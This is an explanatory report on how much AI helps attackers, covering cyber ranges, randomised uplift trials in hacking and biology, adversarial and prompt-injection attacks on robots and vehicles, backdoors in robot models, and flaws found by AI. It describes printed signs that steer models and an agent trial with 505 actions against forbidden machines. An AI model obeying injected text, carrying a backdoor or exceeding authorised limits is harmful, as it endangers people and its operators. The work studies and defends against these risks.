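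There is some evidence that active defence helps. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports a test in which an automated defender closed connections and changed the network's rules during the attack. The attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the set-up. Alias Robotics sells this kind of defence, so independent tests would be more convincing.

Ranges also differ from real networks in ways that could make an attack harder or easier. Zorz points out that Zero Energy is small and keeps everything on its own premises, whereas most organisations use cloud services to manage accounts and security, which a model would also have to deal with. But Zero Energy also lacks employees to trick and forgotten old equipment, which often give attackers a way in.

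Many real systems are much less secure than Zero Energy. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that when models from four companies reached real systems during security tests in summer 2026, most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. Zero Energy may therefore be harder to break into than the systems of poorly protected organisations, but it is probably easier than those of a bank with a security team working around the clock.

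### Computing budgets

A model that fails with a small token budget may succeed with a larger one. In their paper on the two earlier ranges, AISI's researchers found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. The larger budget required no extra skill from the person running the model. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, where AISI stopped. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens.

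Failures in these tests are therefore weaker evidence than successes. A success shows that a model can complete an attack under the test conditions, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a higher token limit, a better scaffold or occasional advice from a human expert. AISI kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens in its time-horizon tests to compare models over time, and it acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do.

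Each attempt cost $168 in computing and succeeded close to 100% of the time, so an attacker would need a payoff of only a little over $168 to cover the computing. The other steps of the attack would add to the cost. GPT-6.2 Astra did the same job for 61% less than GPT-6 Astra, and if prices keep falling like this, computing will soon be a trivial part of the total.

### Safeguards

AISI switched off the Astra models' safeguards, the training and filters that normally make them refuse to help with attacks. This is the right way to find out what a model can do, but it doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get it to do.

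OpenAI has measured the second of these separately, using jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of them in its hacking tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can rephrase a refused request and try again, so a determined attacker might succeed more often than the remaining 8.5% suggests. But a long attack takes many requests, and OpenAI monitors accounts it considers high-risk and limits them more strictly.

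Safeguards like these offer little protection if someone steals the weights. OpenAI's account monitoring doesn't apply to open-weight models, which people can also retrain to stop refusing. AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in hacking ability. The gap had narrowed when it later tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading open-weight models. If the gap stays below six months, an open-weight model that can break into a network like Zero Energy should appear by the middle of 2027.

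## Trials measuring how much AI helps attackers

Kovacs reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026) that AI models acting alone have beaten AISI's hardest cyber range. Such tests don't measure how much AI helps a person, which depends on what the person could already do. A skilled hacker may need no help, and a beginner might find the same instructions with a search engine. Beginners may also ask the wrong questions or fail to notice that an answer is wrong.

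A randomised trial measures this uplift directly because it assigns people at random to work with AI or with only the usual tools, so the two groups should be alike on average in skill, patience and everything else. Researchers can then attribute a difference in results to the AI, as AISI explains, provided the difference is too large to be due to chance.

Comparisons without random assignment are harder to interpret. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that teams with AI solved hacking challenges faster, while the top human team solved more of them. The teams may also have differed in talent, so neither result shows how much AI helped. Cases of real attackers who consulted chatbots have a similar problem, because nobody knows how those attackers would have done without one.

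### The RAND hacking trial

AISI commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to run a trial with people below expert level (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants worked on hacking challenges. Half of them could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges included three complete attack chains and covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

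AI's effects on completion rates were generally not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced them. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, and did less to improve their work at every later step.

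Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either. The figures also cover only people who finished. If AI helped some slower people finish, they would have lowered the AI group's average speed and hidden part of the benefit.

Models refused requests from half of the participants who had AI, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured how much AI with safeguards helped participants. An open-weight model retrained not to refuse might have helped them more.

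### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Each participant either completes a chain or doesn't. If about half of them succeed, the variance of one person's result is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. With about 78 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two success rates is √(2 × 0.25 / 78), or 0.08, so gaps of around 8 percentage points would be common even if AI had no effect.

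A trial can reliably detect a real effect only if the effect is at least about 2.8 times the standard error. This multiplier is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of passing it. The smallest effect the trial could reliably detect was therefore about 22 percentage points. Detecting an effect of 5 percentage points would take roughly 1,570 people in each group.

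Estimates within a skill tier are less precise. If half of the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, the smallest reliably detectable effect would be 32 points. A comparison of that size would miss a real gain of 18 points almost two times out of three. The observed 18-point gain would be compatible with a true effect anywhere from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 40.

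The evidence that novices gain more than technical people is even weaker. Novices gained 18 points and technical people gained 5, a difference of 13 points, but with four groups of 39, the standard error of that difference would be 16 points.

These figures assume a success rate near one half, which is the least favourable case. If only about 10% of people succeed, a trial with 78 people per group can detect an effect of about 13 percentage points. But when almost nobody succeeds, the completion rate can hide real differences in progress, which statisticians call a floor effect. Suppose a chain has ten steps, and AI gets people to step eight when they would otherwise have stopped at step two. The completion rate is zero in both groups, although the people with AI came much closer to finishing.

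Non-experts using chatbots from 2025 rarely completed the hard chains. The results don't show how much better the AI would have had to be for them to succeed, but a small improvement turned out to be enough.

### The same challenges with an agent

RAND later gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers gave the agent instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

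Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. That is plausible, but they did not test it on novices, who might give worse instructions or run into refusals. One model also saved time and money by building on another's progress against the same target. Still, the follow-up indicates that non-experts in the trial failed the hard chains partly because the AI of the time could only advise them, so they had to do the work themselves.

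In a later trial, reported in *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an agent from the start. They recruited 40 people, paired them mainly by penetration-testing experience, and randomly chose one person in each pair to use Claude Code, running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Everyone had eight hours to attack their own copy of the same network, and experts graded the severity of the weaknesses each participant found.

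Participants with the agent scored 66 points on average, compared with 27 for those without it. They did better than their partners in 18 of the 20 pairs. If the agent had made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 2,500 trials.

This trial had about a quarter as many participants as RAND's, but its result was much clearer because the effect was larger and the pairing removed some of the differences in skill that would otherwise have obscured it. A points score also gives credit for partial progress, which avoids much of the floor effect.

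The agent helped most with getting past the outward-facing machines. Thirteen of the 20 people who had it found weaknesses in the internal network, compared with three of the 20 who didn't. However, the highest individual score, 158, went to someone working without AI.

Yu and colleagues also ran the agent once by itself. It scored 76, more than the average person using it, but never got into the internal network. With only one run, that failure could be bad luck, and a stronger model might have succeeded. But it suggests that people helped by choosing targets and redirecting the agent when it was stuck.

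The agent also made people more likely to attack machines they had been told to leave alone. Fifteen people with the agent did this, compared with two without. Four of the 15 took 87% of the agent group's 505 forbidden actions. This is mainly a problem for companies that use such agents to test their own defences, since criminals have no authorised limits to respect.

### Trials in biology

The route from AI advice to physical harm is best measured in biology, because researchers have tested whether novices can do laboratory work, not just describe it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models, with the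 models' safety filters switched off. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and the graders didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). AI seemed to help more with individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

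Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The data are therefore consistent with AI modestly reducing the chance of success or greatly increasing it, but a fourfold increase is very unlikely. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

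That planned comparison also had a floor effect. The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and the trial was large enough to detect that difference. At the actual base rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 12%.

Forecasters also expected more success, predicting rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. That estimate is a judgement, since no trial could measure the risk directly.

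One explanation for the small effect is that laboratory work requires practical skill, which text can't easily teach. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and notebooks and found another cause. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having chosen the right materials. Only 29 of them had used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

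Many of the failures thus came from a planning step that required no manual skill, and the models had often given wrong advice about it. The reanalysis found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. A repeat of the trial could well show more uplift, though nobody can tell how many of the people who planned badly would have failed at the lab work anyway.

Studies of work done entirely on computers have found much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who worked without AI.

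This study was not fully randomised. Ten of the participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, which could affect the results if they improved with practice. Unlike in the RAND trial, safeguards were little obstacle, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted.

Planning an attack falls between answering questions about it and carrying it out. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights, 527 non-experts wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons but did not carry out any part of them. One group had only public tools such as a search engine, another used an unreleased AI model, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised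 the plan with it on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and was at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. Only the uplift for radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then added safeguards, and the uplift no longer met the standard when the model was retested.

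The study shows how far a model's ability can differ from the uplift it provides. Experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level in 69% of the chemical plans and 68% of the radiological ones, yet only the radiological plans showed material uplift. The standard for material uplift was strict and most groups had about 45 people, so the study could have missed smaller gains. It may also have overstated the gains from AI, because no group revised its plans without AI and some of the improvement on the second day may have come from the extra time.

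### Programming a robot dog

An attacker who wants to use a robot first has to learn to control unfamiliar hardware. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much AI helps with this, using a harmless task. It randomly split eight of the company's staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and gave each team a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude.

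The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage came in connecting to the robot and its sensors. The other team believed some wrong information online, gave up on the easiest method and made no progress until the organisers gave it a hint.

Claude didn't help with everything. The team without it was faster at writing a program to steer the robot, though the program was harder to use. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. It also once sent its robot towards the other team's table because nobody had worked out how far the robot would travel. By the end of the day, its robot could find the ball and push it around but couldn't bring it back.

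The eight participants worked in two teams, so the experiment compared only one team with another. A single good decision about how to connect to the robot could have produced most of the gap between them. The staff also used Claude every day, and Anthropic acknowledges that losing access to it may have disoriented them more than it would other people.

When the company returned to the experiment in 2026, it needed only one person, to plug in a laptop and approve Claude's commands. *Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 took less than ten minutes on average to do the four tasks that both teams had completed in the original experiment. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361. The model used in that experiment could not do the tasks alone.

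Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It could move the robot into position behind the ball, but it controlled the push poorly. People using the handheld controller could manage the push after some practice, because they kept watching the ball and correcting their course.

### When the AI no longer needs the person

Across hacking, biology and robotics, AI helped people most with getting started and work they could do on a computer. It helped less when they had to complete a long sequence of steps without a serious mistake, or when success depended on handling physical things. But the trials differed in more than their subject. The weak results in hacking and laboratory biology came from chatbots available in 2025, while the strong hacking result came from a 2026 agent used by people with some experience. Nobody has yet repeated the laboratory trial with 2026 models, so it's unclear how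 much of the difficulty with physical work will remain.

If an AI agent can complete an attack by itself, a novice's best strategy may be to leave it alone, so a trial's result also depends on whether the novice does so. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. In such cases, a trial can find little uplift because participants used the AI badly, even though an attacker could get a better result with less effort by letting it work alone. It is then more useful to ask what the agent can do, who can get access to it and whether its safeguards hold.

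Trials are also slow compared with AI progress. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026), and four new leading models came out while it was running. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests still predict what people can do. It also warns that trials may underestimate real uplift, since attackers could have months to learn how to use a model and build tools around it.

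Trials remain useful where people still contribute something, such as doing laboratory work or steering the AI, as Yu and colleagues' participants did to get into the internal network. Trials could also measure how much AI helps defenders. RAND's challenges had no active defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests should include people who can detect and respond to attacks. Comparing results when AI is given to both sides, either side alone or neither would show whether it helps attackers more than defenders.

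## Experiments on robots and vehicles

A robot or self-driving car acts on what its sensors record, so an attacker may be able to change its behavior by changing its surroundings. Researchers have tested such attacks in simulations, in laboratories and on cars sold to the public. The setting matters because an attack that works on a photograph can fail on a moving car.

### From camera to brakes

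*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) divides a typical camera-based driving system into sensing, perception, tracking, trajectory prediction and motion planning. Suppose a van is blocking the road ahead. The camera turns light into a grid of numbers called pixels. A perception model uses the pixels to draw a box around the van and outputs a confidence score that the box contains a vehicle. The system ignores boxes that score below a threshold.

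Tracking software then links the boxes from one frame to the next, and prediction software estimates where the van will be in a few seconds. A planner chooses a path and a speed, and a controller turns them into steering and braking. Each stage relies on the one before, so an error in the box can affect the braking.

Newer robots often combine some of these stages. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text. Given an image of a scene, it can output "stop", which ordinary software then carries out. A vision-language-action model turns images and an instruction directly into movements.

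An attacker can change the surroundings of a robot or vehicle, for example by putting up a printed pattern, without touching the machine. They can also tamper with the model during training, exploit a flaw in the machine's other software, or send the machine commands over a radio link such as Bluetooth.

Researchers usually design a pattern by adjusting it until a model misreads it. This is easiest with a copy of the target model. Without one, they use a substitute model and hope the pattern transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

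### Altered road signs

In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) trace the classic stop-sign experiments to a 2018 paper by Eykholt and colleagues, who fooled image classifiers by altering real signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-reading system, in real driving conditions.

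The 2018 method still works on some models. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers stuck two paper bars on a speed-limit sign and photographed it from four distances. Four ordinary classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and versions trained to resist such attacks in 12 of 16. But the longest distance was 4.6 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in a third of a second. A real car would normally have read the sign from much farther away.

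In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether such attacks work on cars from some of the best-selling brands in the United States. They drove four car models from 2023 and 2024 at 5 mph across an empty rooftop car park, starting about 50 metres or more from the sign. They tried three published methods for hiding a sign from the car, each designed on two substitute AI models. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limit signs, which made 30 combinations of attack, car and sign. They tested each combination three times.

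The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both of which involved the same car's stop-sign reader. The overall success rate was therefore 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested transfer between models. Poor copies of the attacks probably don't explain the gap, because the copies worked about as well as the originals, or better, on the models used in the original papers. However, each combination was run only three times, and an attack that worked 30% of the time would fail all three runs about a third of the time.

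Wang and colleagues suggest that one reason the attacks failed is that the cars store signs they have already detected. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An attack on such a car has to hide the sign at every moment when the car could read it. If there are ten such moments and the attack works 90% of the time at each, independently, it hides the sign on only about 35% of drives.

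Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it also resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. The patterns may have transferred badly to the cars' models.

The same memory makes it easier to make a car detect a sign that doesn't exist, since the attack has to succeed only once. If a fake sign had ten chances to register on each drive, with a 10% success rate at each, it would register on 65% of drives. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of attack with pictures that look like logos or street art. The researchers drove two commercial cars past the pictures ten times in each scenario, on a sunny afternoon. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign in 97% of runs.

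That experiment measured what appeared on the dashboard. Ma and colleagues used a simulator to test whether a car would act on a fake stop sign. The car stopped for their sign in all ten runs but never for older attacks, because their sign could be detected from farther away. One open model detected it from 30 metres but detected an older attack from only about 15, which left the car too little time to react.

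Their results on open models also varied with conditions. The fake stop sign's success rate fell from 85% in sunshine to 48% at night. At 25–30 metres, it ranged from 17% to 100% depending on the model. The disguise was also imperfect, because although only 21% of the people they surveyed took the picture for a real sign, fewer than half (41%) thought it was something they might see in daily life.

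### Distance, light and the rest of the system

Some attacks don't need a specially computed pattern. A stereo camera estimates distance by comparing two images taken from slightly different positions, because a nearby object shifts more between them than a distant one. If an object has a repeating pattern, the software may match part of it in one image with the wrong part in the other. If this mismatch doubles the apparent shift, the software estimates half the true distance.

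In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used this effect to make obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer on a commercial camera. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a popular self-driving framework. The attack also worked at up to 40 km/h, but only in simulation. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), simple black-and-white stripes can have this effect.

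Ordinary flashing lights can also disrupt object detection. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) used the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 to film a car fitted with emergency lights. Object detectors recognised the car with a confidence above 0.9 when the lights were off, but the confidence of three detectors repeatedly dropped below 0.4 when the lights were on, low enough for a system to miss the car. The effect also appeared in footage from six other driver-assistance cameras.

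Sixteen crashes in which Teslas on autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles prompted the experiment. It can't show what caused them, because Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's own detector and ran open-source ones on the footage instead. The American road safety regulator told them it knew of driver-assistance systems that had responded badly to flashing lights. This weakness could cause an accident or help an attacker, whether or not it caused these crashes.

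Fooling the perception model is often not enough to change how the vehicle drives. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) tested patterns printed on pedestrians' T-shirts to make a self-driving car detect stop signs. In several tests the model often mistook the pedestrians for signs, but the vehicle didn't stop. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that defeated a detector more than 70% of the time had no effect on the complete system. Success rates from tests of a single component are therefore likely to overstate the danger.

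Some attacks change how the machine moves. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes a patterned umbrella that drew camera drones, including DJI and HoverAir models, dangerously close to the person they were following. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes using patterns on a car to steer the vehicle behind it towards a chosen destination, in simulation and on a small model car.

### Robots that obey written signs

A machine that can read may follow instructions on a physical sign that its owner didn't write. This is a form of prompt injection, the same type of attack used against the programming assistant Cline.

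Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested whether printed signs could mislead the model directing a small robot car with another vehicle parked in front of it. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly told the car to proceed about 4% of the time without a sign and 88–93% of the time with one, depending on the sign's position. One GPT-4o reply mentioned a possible collision but treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to go. The signs worked less well on InternVL, an open-weight model, which gave the wrong command 42–54% of the time with a sign and 17% without.

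In a flight simulator, a drone had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof until the researchers put a sign on the other one. It then chose the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs.

Samarakoon and colleagues ran a larger test with notes on a table in front of a robot arm, whose task was to put fruit in a blue basket. The attack succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. A harmless note never caused the error. The models only received photographs and wrote plans, so the arm never moved. The 5,670 trials included ten near-identical repeats of every condition, so each model was tested on only 180 different attack conditions.

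An attack succeeds only if the model notices the note and then complies with it, and the models differed in how often they did each. The success rate is roughly the product of the two probabilities. GPT-4o mentioned the note in 35.1% of trials and complied in 76.7% of those, which gives 27%. Gemini mentioned it more often (52.1%) but complied less often (56.4%), so its success rate was nearly the same. Qwen mentioned it in 24.2% of trials and complied in 20.7% of those.

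Notes that claimed some official authority worked best on GPT-4o and Gemini, and notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Surprisingly, the notes worked more often when the owner's command spelled out the sorting rule. Their success rate on Gemini rose from 21% to 41%, apparently because they then had a stated rule to overwrite.

Simple defences helped a lot. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene cut successful attacks by 75% for GPT-4o and by 99% or more for the other models. Blanking out all text before the model received the image stopped every attack.

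But a robot that can't read is useless for sorting medicines, and could be dangerous on a road. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) gives two examples from edited street scenes, in which an unprotected model followed a billboard's instruction to turn right and drove past a "Road Closed" sign. A good defence has to make the machine ignore the billboard and obey the road sign, which requires judging who put up a piece of text and why. The models Samarakoon and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may be better at this.

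### Models that turn images into movement

Vision-language-action models output a robot's movements without writing out a plan that someone could check. Researchers have attacked them mostly by placing printed patterns in the camera's view. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports real-robot tests in which a pattern cut the success rate at putting a bottle in a pot from 72% to 12%, and at moving a toy tiger between bowls from 58% to 8%. Each figure comes from 50 trials, and the drops are too large to be due to chance. However, the attackers needed some information about the model's internal workings.

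*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) shows how much access to a model helps an attacker. With full access to OpenVLA, an open-weight model, an attack that showed the robot a visual pattern made every task fail. Without access, 86.0% of tasks failed with simulated patterns and 79.3% with physical ones. The model failed 23.5% of tasks even with no pattern and 39.5% with a harmless one, so the attack added fewer failures than these rates suggest. The researchers could also make a real robot arm freeze in a chosen position by showing it the pattern, and let it resume by removing the pattern.

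Adding cameras does little to make a robot safer unless its system can identify which cameras are unreliable. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that a misleading object reduced task success by 14–19% when only one camera could see it, and by 31–40% when three could.

An attacker who can tamper with training can plant a backdoor, which leaves the model working normally until a chosen trigger appears. *AttackVLA* (2025) reports tests on a real robot arm in which two backdoor attacks succeeded 20% and 50% of the time, and an attack that left the model unchanged succeeded 42.5% of the time. All three did worse than in simulation. DeGeurin (2026), in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, describes a test in which a backdoor led a robot to act dangerously. Patel (2026), in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn*, reports that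 the researchers also built PROTEA, a defence that checks for unsafe plans before the robot carries them out.

### Flaws in robots on sale

Attackers can control a robot by taking over its computer instead of deceiving its cameras. In August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme showed how to take full control of the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, from within Bluetooth range and without a password (summarized in Modern Robotics, *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers*, 2026). A separate route used a cable or the robot's own Wi-Fi. Laskov notes in *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* (2026) that both routes require the attacker to be nearby.

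A year earlier, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) had rated the G1's security B+, largely because one layer of its encryption withstood more than 500 attempts to break it. But strong encryption in one place doesn't help much if an attacker can get in somewhere else, and in the same month *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) described a critical Bluetooth flaw in the G1 and four other Unitree models.

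Unitree's robot dogs have had similar problems. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) lists ten flaws in the Go2, including an encryption key written into the software. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) found that security varies widely between makers and that many in the field treat Boston Dynamics' Spot as the benchmark.

### More machines, and more shared flaws

Robots are becoming more capable and more common. In a November 2026 test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, GPT-6.2 Astra, a model not built specifically for robots, controlled a simulated humanoid and succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. The same month, Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. A company can now connect a general model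 to a machine strong enough to injure someone, and the machine will then have any weakness the model has, such as a tendency to obey written notes.

Patterns tuned to one model often fail on another, so an attack spreads further among machines that share a model. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, an older fake stop sign worked 98.6% of the time on the model it was designed for and no more than about 20% of the time on seven others. An attacker also has to put the pattern where each victim will pass. Both constraints limit the damage from altered signs, but differences between models offer less protection if many manufacturers build on the same open-weight model, because attackers can download an exact copy and design their patterns on it.

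Shared software removes even more of the protection. If 10,000 robots each have an independent 1% chance of being vulnerable to a takeover, about 100 will be vulnerable, and there is almost no chance that all of them will be. If they instead run identical software with a 1% chance of containing a flaw that allows a takeover, the expected number is still 100, but there is a 99% chance that none are vulnerable and a 1% chance that all 10,000 are. A city could probably cope with 100 hijacked delivery robots, but 10,000 at once might overwhelm its emergency services.

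Something similar has already happened with much less dangerous machines. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that a researcher found 13 million conversations exposed and what appeared to be the company's whole active fleet open to remote takeover. Modern Robotics reports a flaw that let Shark robot vacuums command each other, but describes the practical risk to most British households as small for now.

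A flaw that requires Bluetooth range is harder to exploit on this scale because an attacker has to get close to each robot, but a flaw in the maker's online service has no such limit. Shared software also helps defenders, since a single patch can protect every machine if it exists and reaches them all. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), which covered the G1 takeover, could not confirm which versions of the robot's software, if any, had fixed the flaws.

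## AI-found flaws in software and encryption

People recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). Many of these flaws had existed for years before anybody noticed them, so the increase doesn't mean that software has become worse. Whether finding them makes people safer depends on who else finds them and how long repairs take.

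### How many flaws attackers use

Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, and VulnCheck found that this share has stayed roughly the same. If it holds, doubling the number of recorded vulnerabilities would roughly double the number exploited. At 1.4%, the 2025 total of under 50,000 would include fewer than 700 exploited vulnerabilities, while a total of 100,000 would include 1,400.

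If the extra flaws had all been useless to attackers, the exploited share would have fallen to about 0.7%. It didn't, so AI probably isn't finding only trivial bugs. But the figures don't show that attackers used the flaws AI found, and they leave out attacks that nobody noticed. They also include flaws recorded in October and November, which attackers have had little time to exploit.

Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). Microsoft bundles many fixes into one update, so customers don't have to install 1,400 separate patches, but a company that skips a month of updates now misses far more fixes than it used to.

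Smaller software projects, many of which depend on volunteers, have a harder time keeping up. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws found by AI, including those from Project Glasswing, its effort to secure important software with its models. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% of these flaws were therefore marked as fixed.

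The true share may be higher, because repairs can take time to appear in a ledger, and some of the reports may have been too recent to act on. But the AI systems in DARPA's contest patched most of the flaws they found, so a lack of AI-written patches is probably not the main obstacle. Outside a contest, a maintainer also has to confirm that the flaw is real, check that the patch doesn't break anything and release a new version, which users then have to install.

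### A race to find the same flaw

Suppose a defender finds a flaw that no attacker knows about. Let r be the rate per year at which attackers find that flaw, and let T be the number of years it takes to fix it everywhere. On any one day, the chance that attackers find it is about r/365. The chance that they miss it every day for T years is (1 − r/365)^(365T), which is very close to exp(−rT). The chance that they find it before it is fixed everywhere is therefore about 1 − exp(−rT).

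If r is 0.5, attackers take two years on average to find the flaw. With a repair time of three months (T = 0.25), they have a 12% chance of finding it before defenders have fixed it everywhere. If AI makes attackers four times as fast, r rises to 2 and their chance rises to 39%. This chance depends only on the product of r and T, so to bring it back to 12%, defenders would also have to become four times as fast and fix the flaw everywhere in about three weeks.

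These rates are illustrative. For comparison, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from before modern AI. It estimated that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the underlying flaws each year, which corresponds to an r of about 0.06. That figure excludes flaws that outsiders found but did not disclose. The table shows the chance that attackers find a flaw before the repair is finished.

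| Time to fix everywhere | r = 0.06 | r = 0.5 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | 0.3% | 3% | 11% |
| Three months | 1.5% | 12% | 39% |
| One year | 6% | 39% | 86% |
| Four years | 21% | 86% | over 99.9% |

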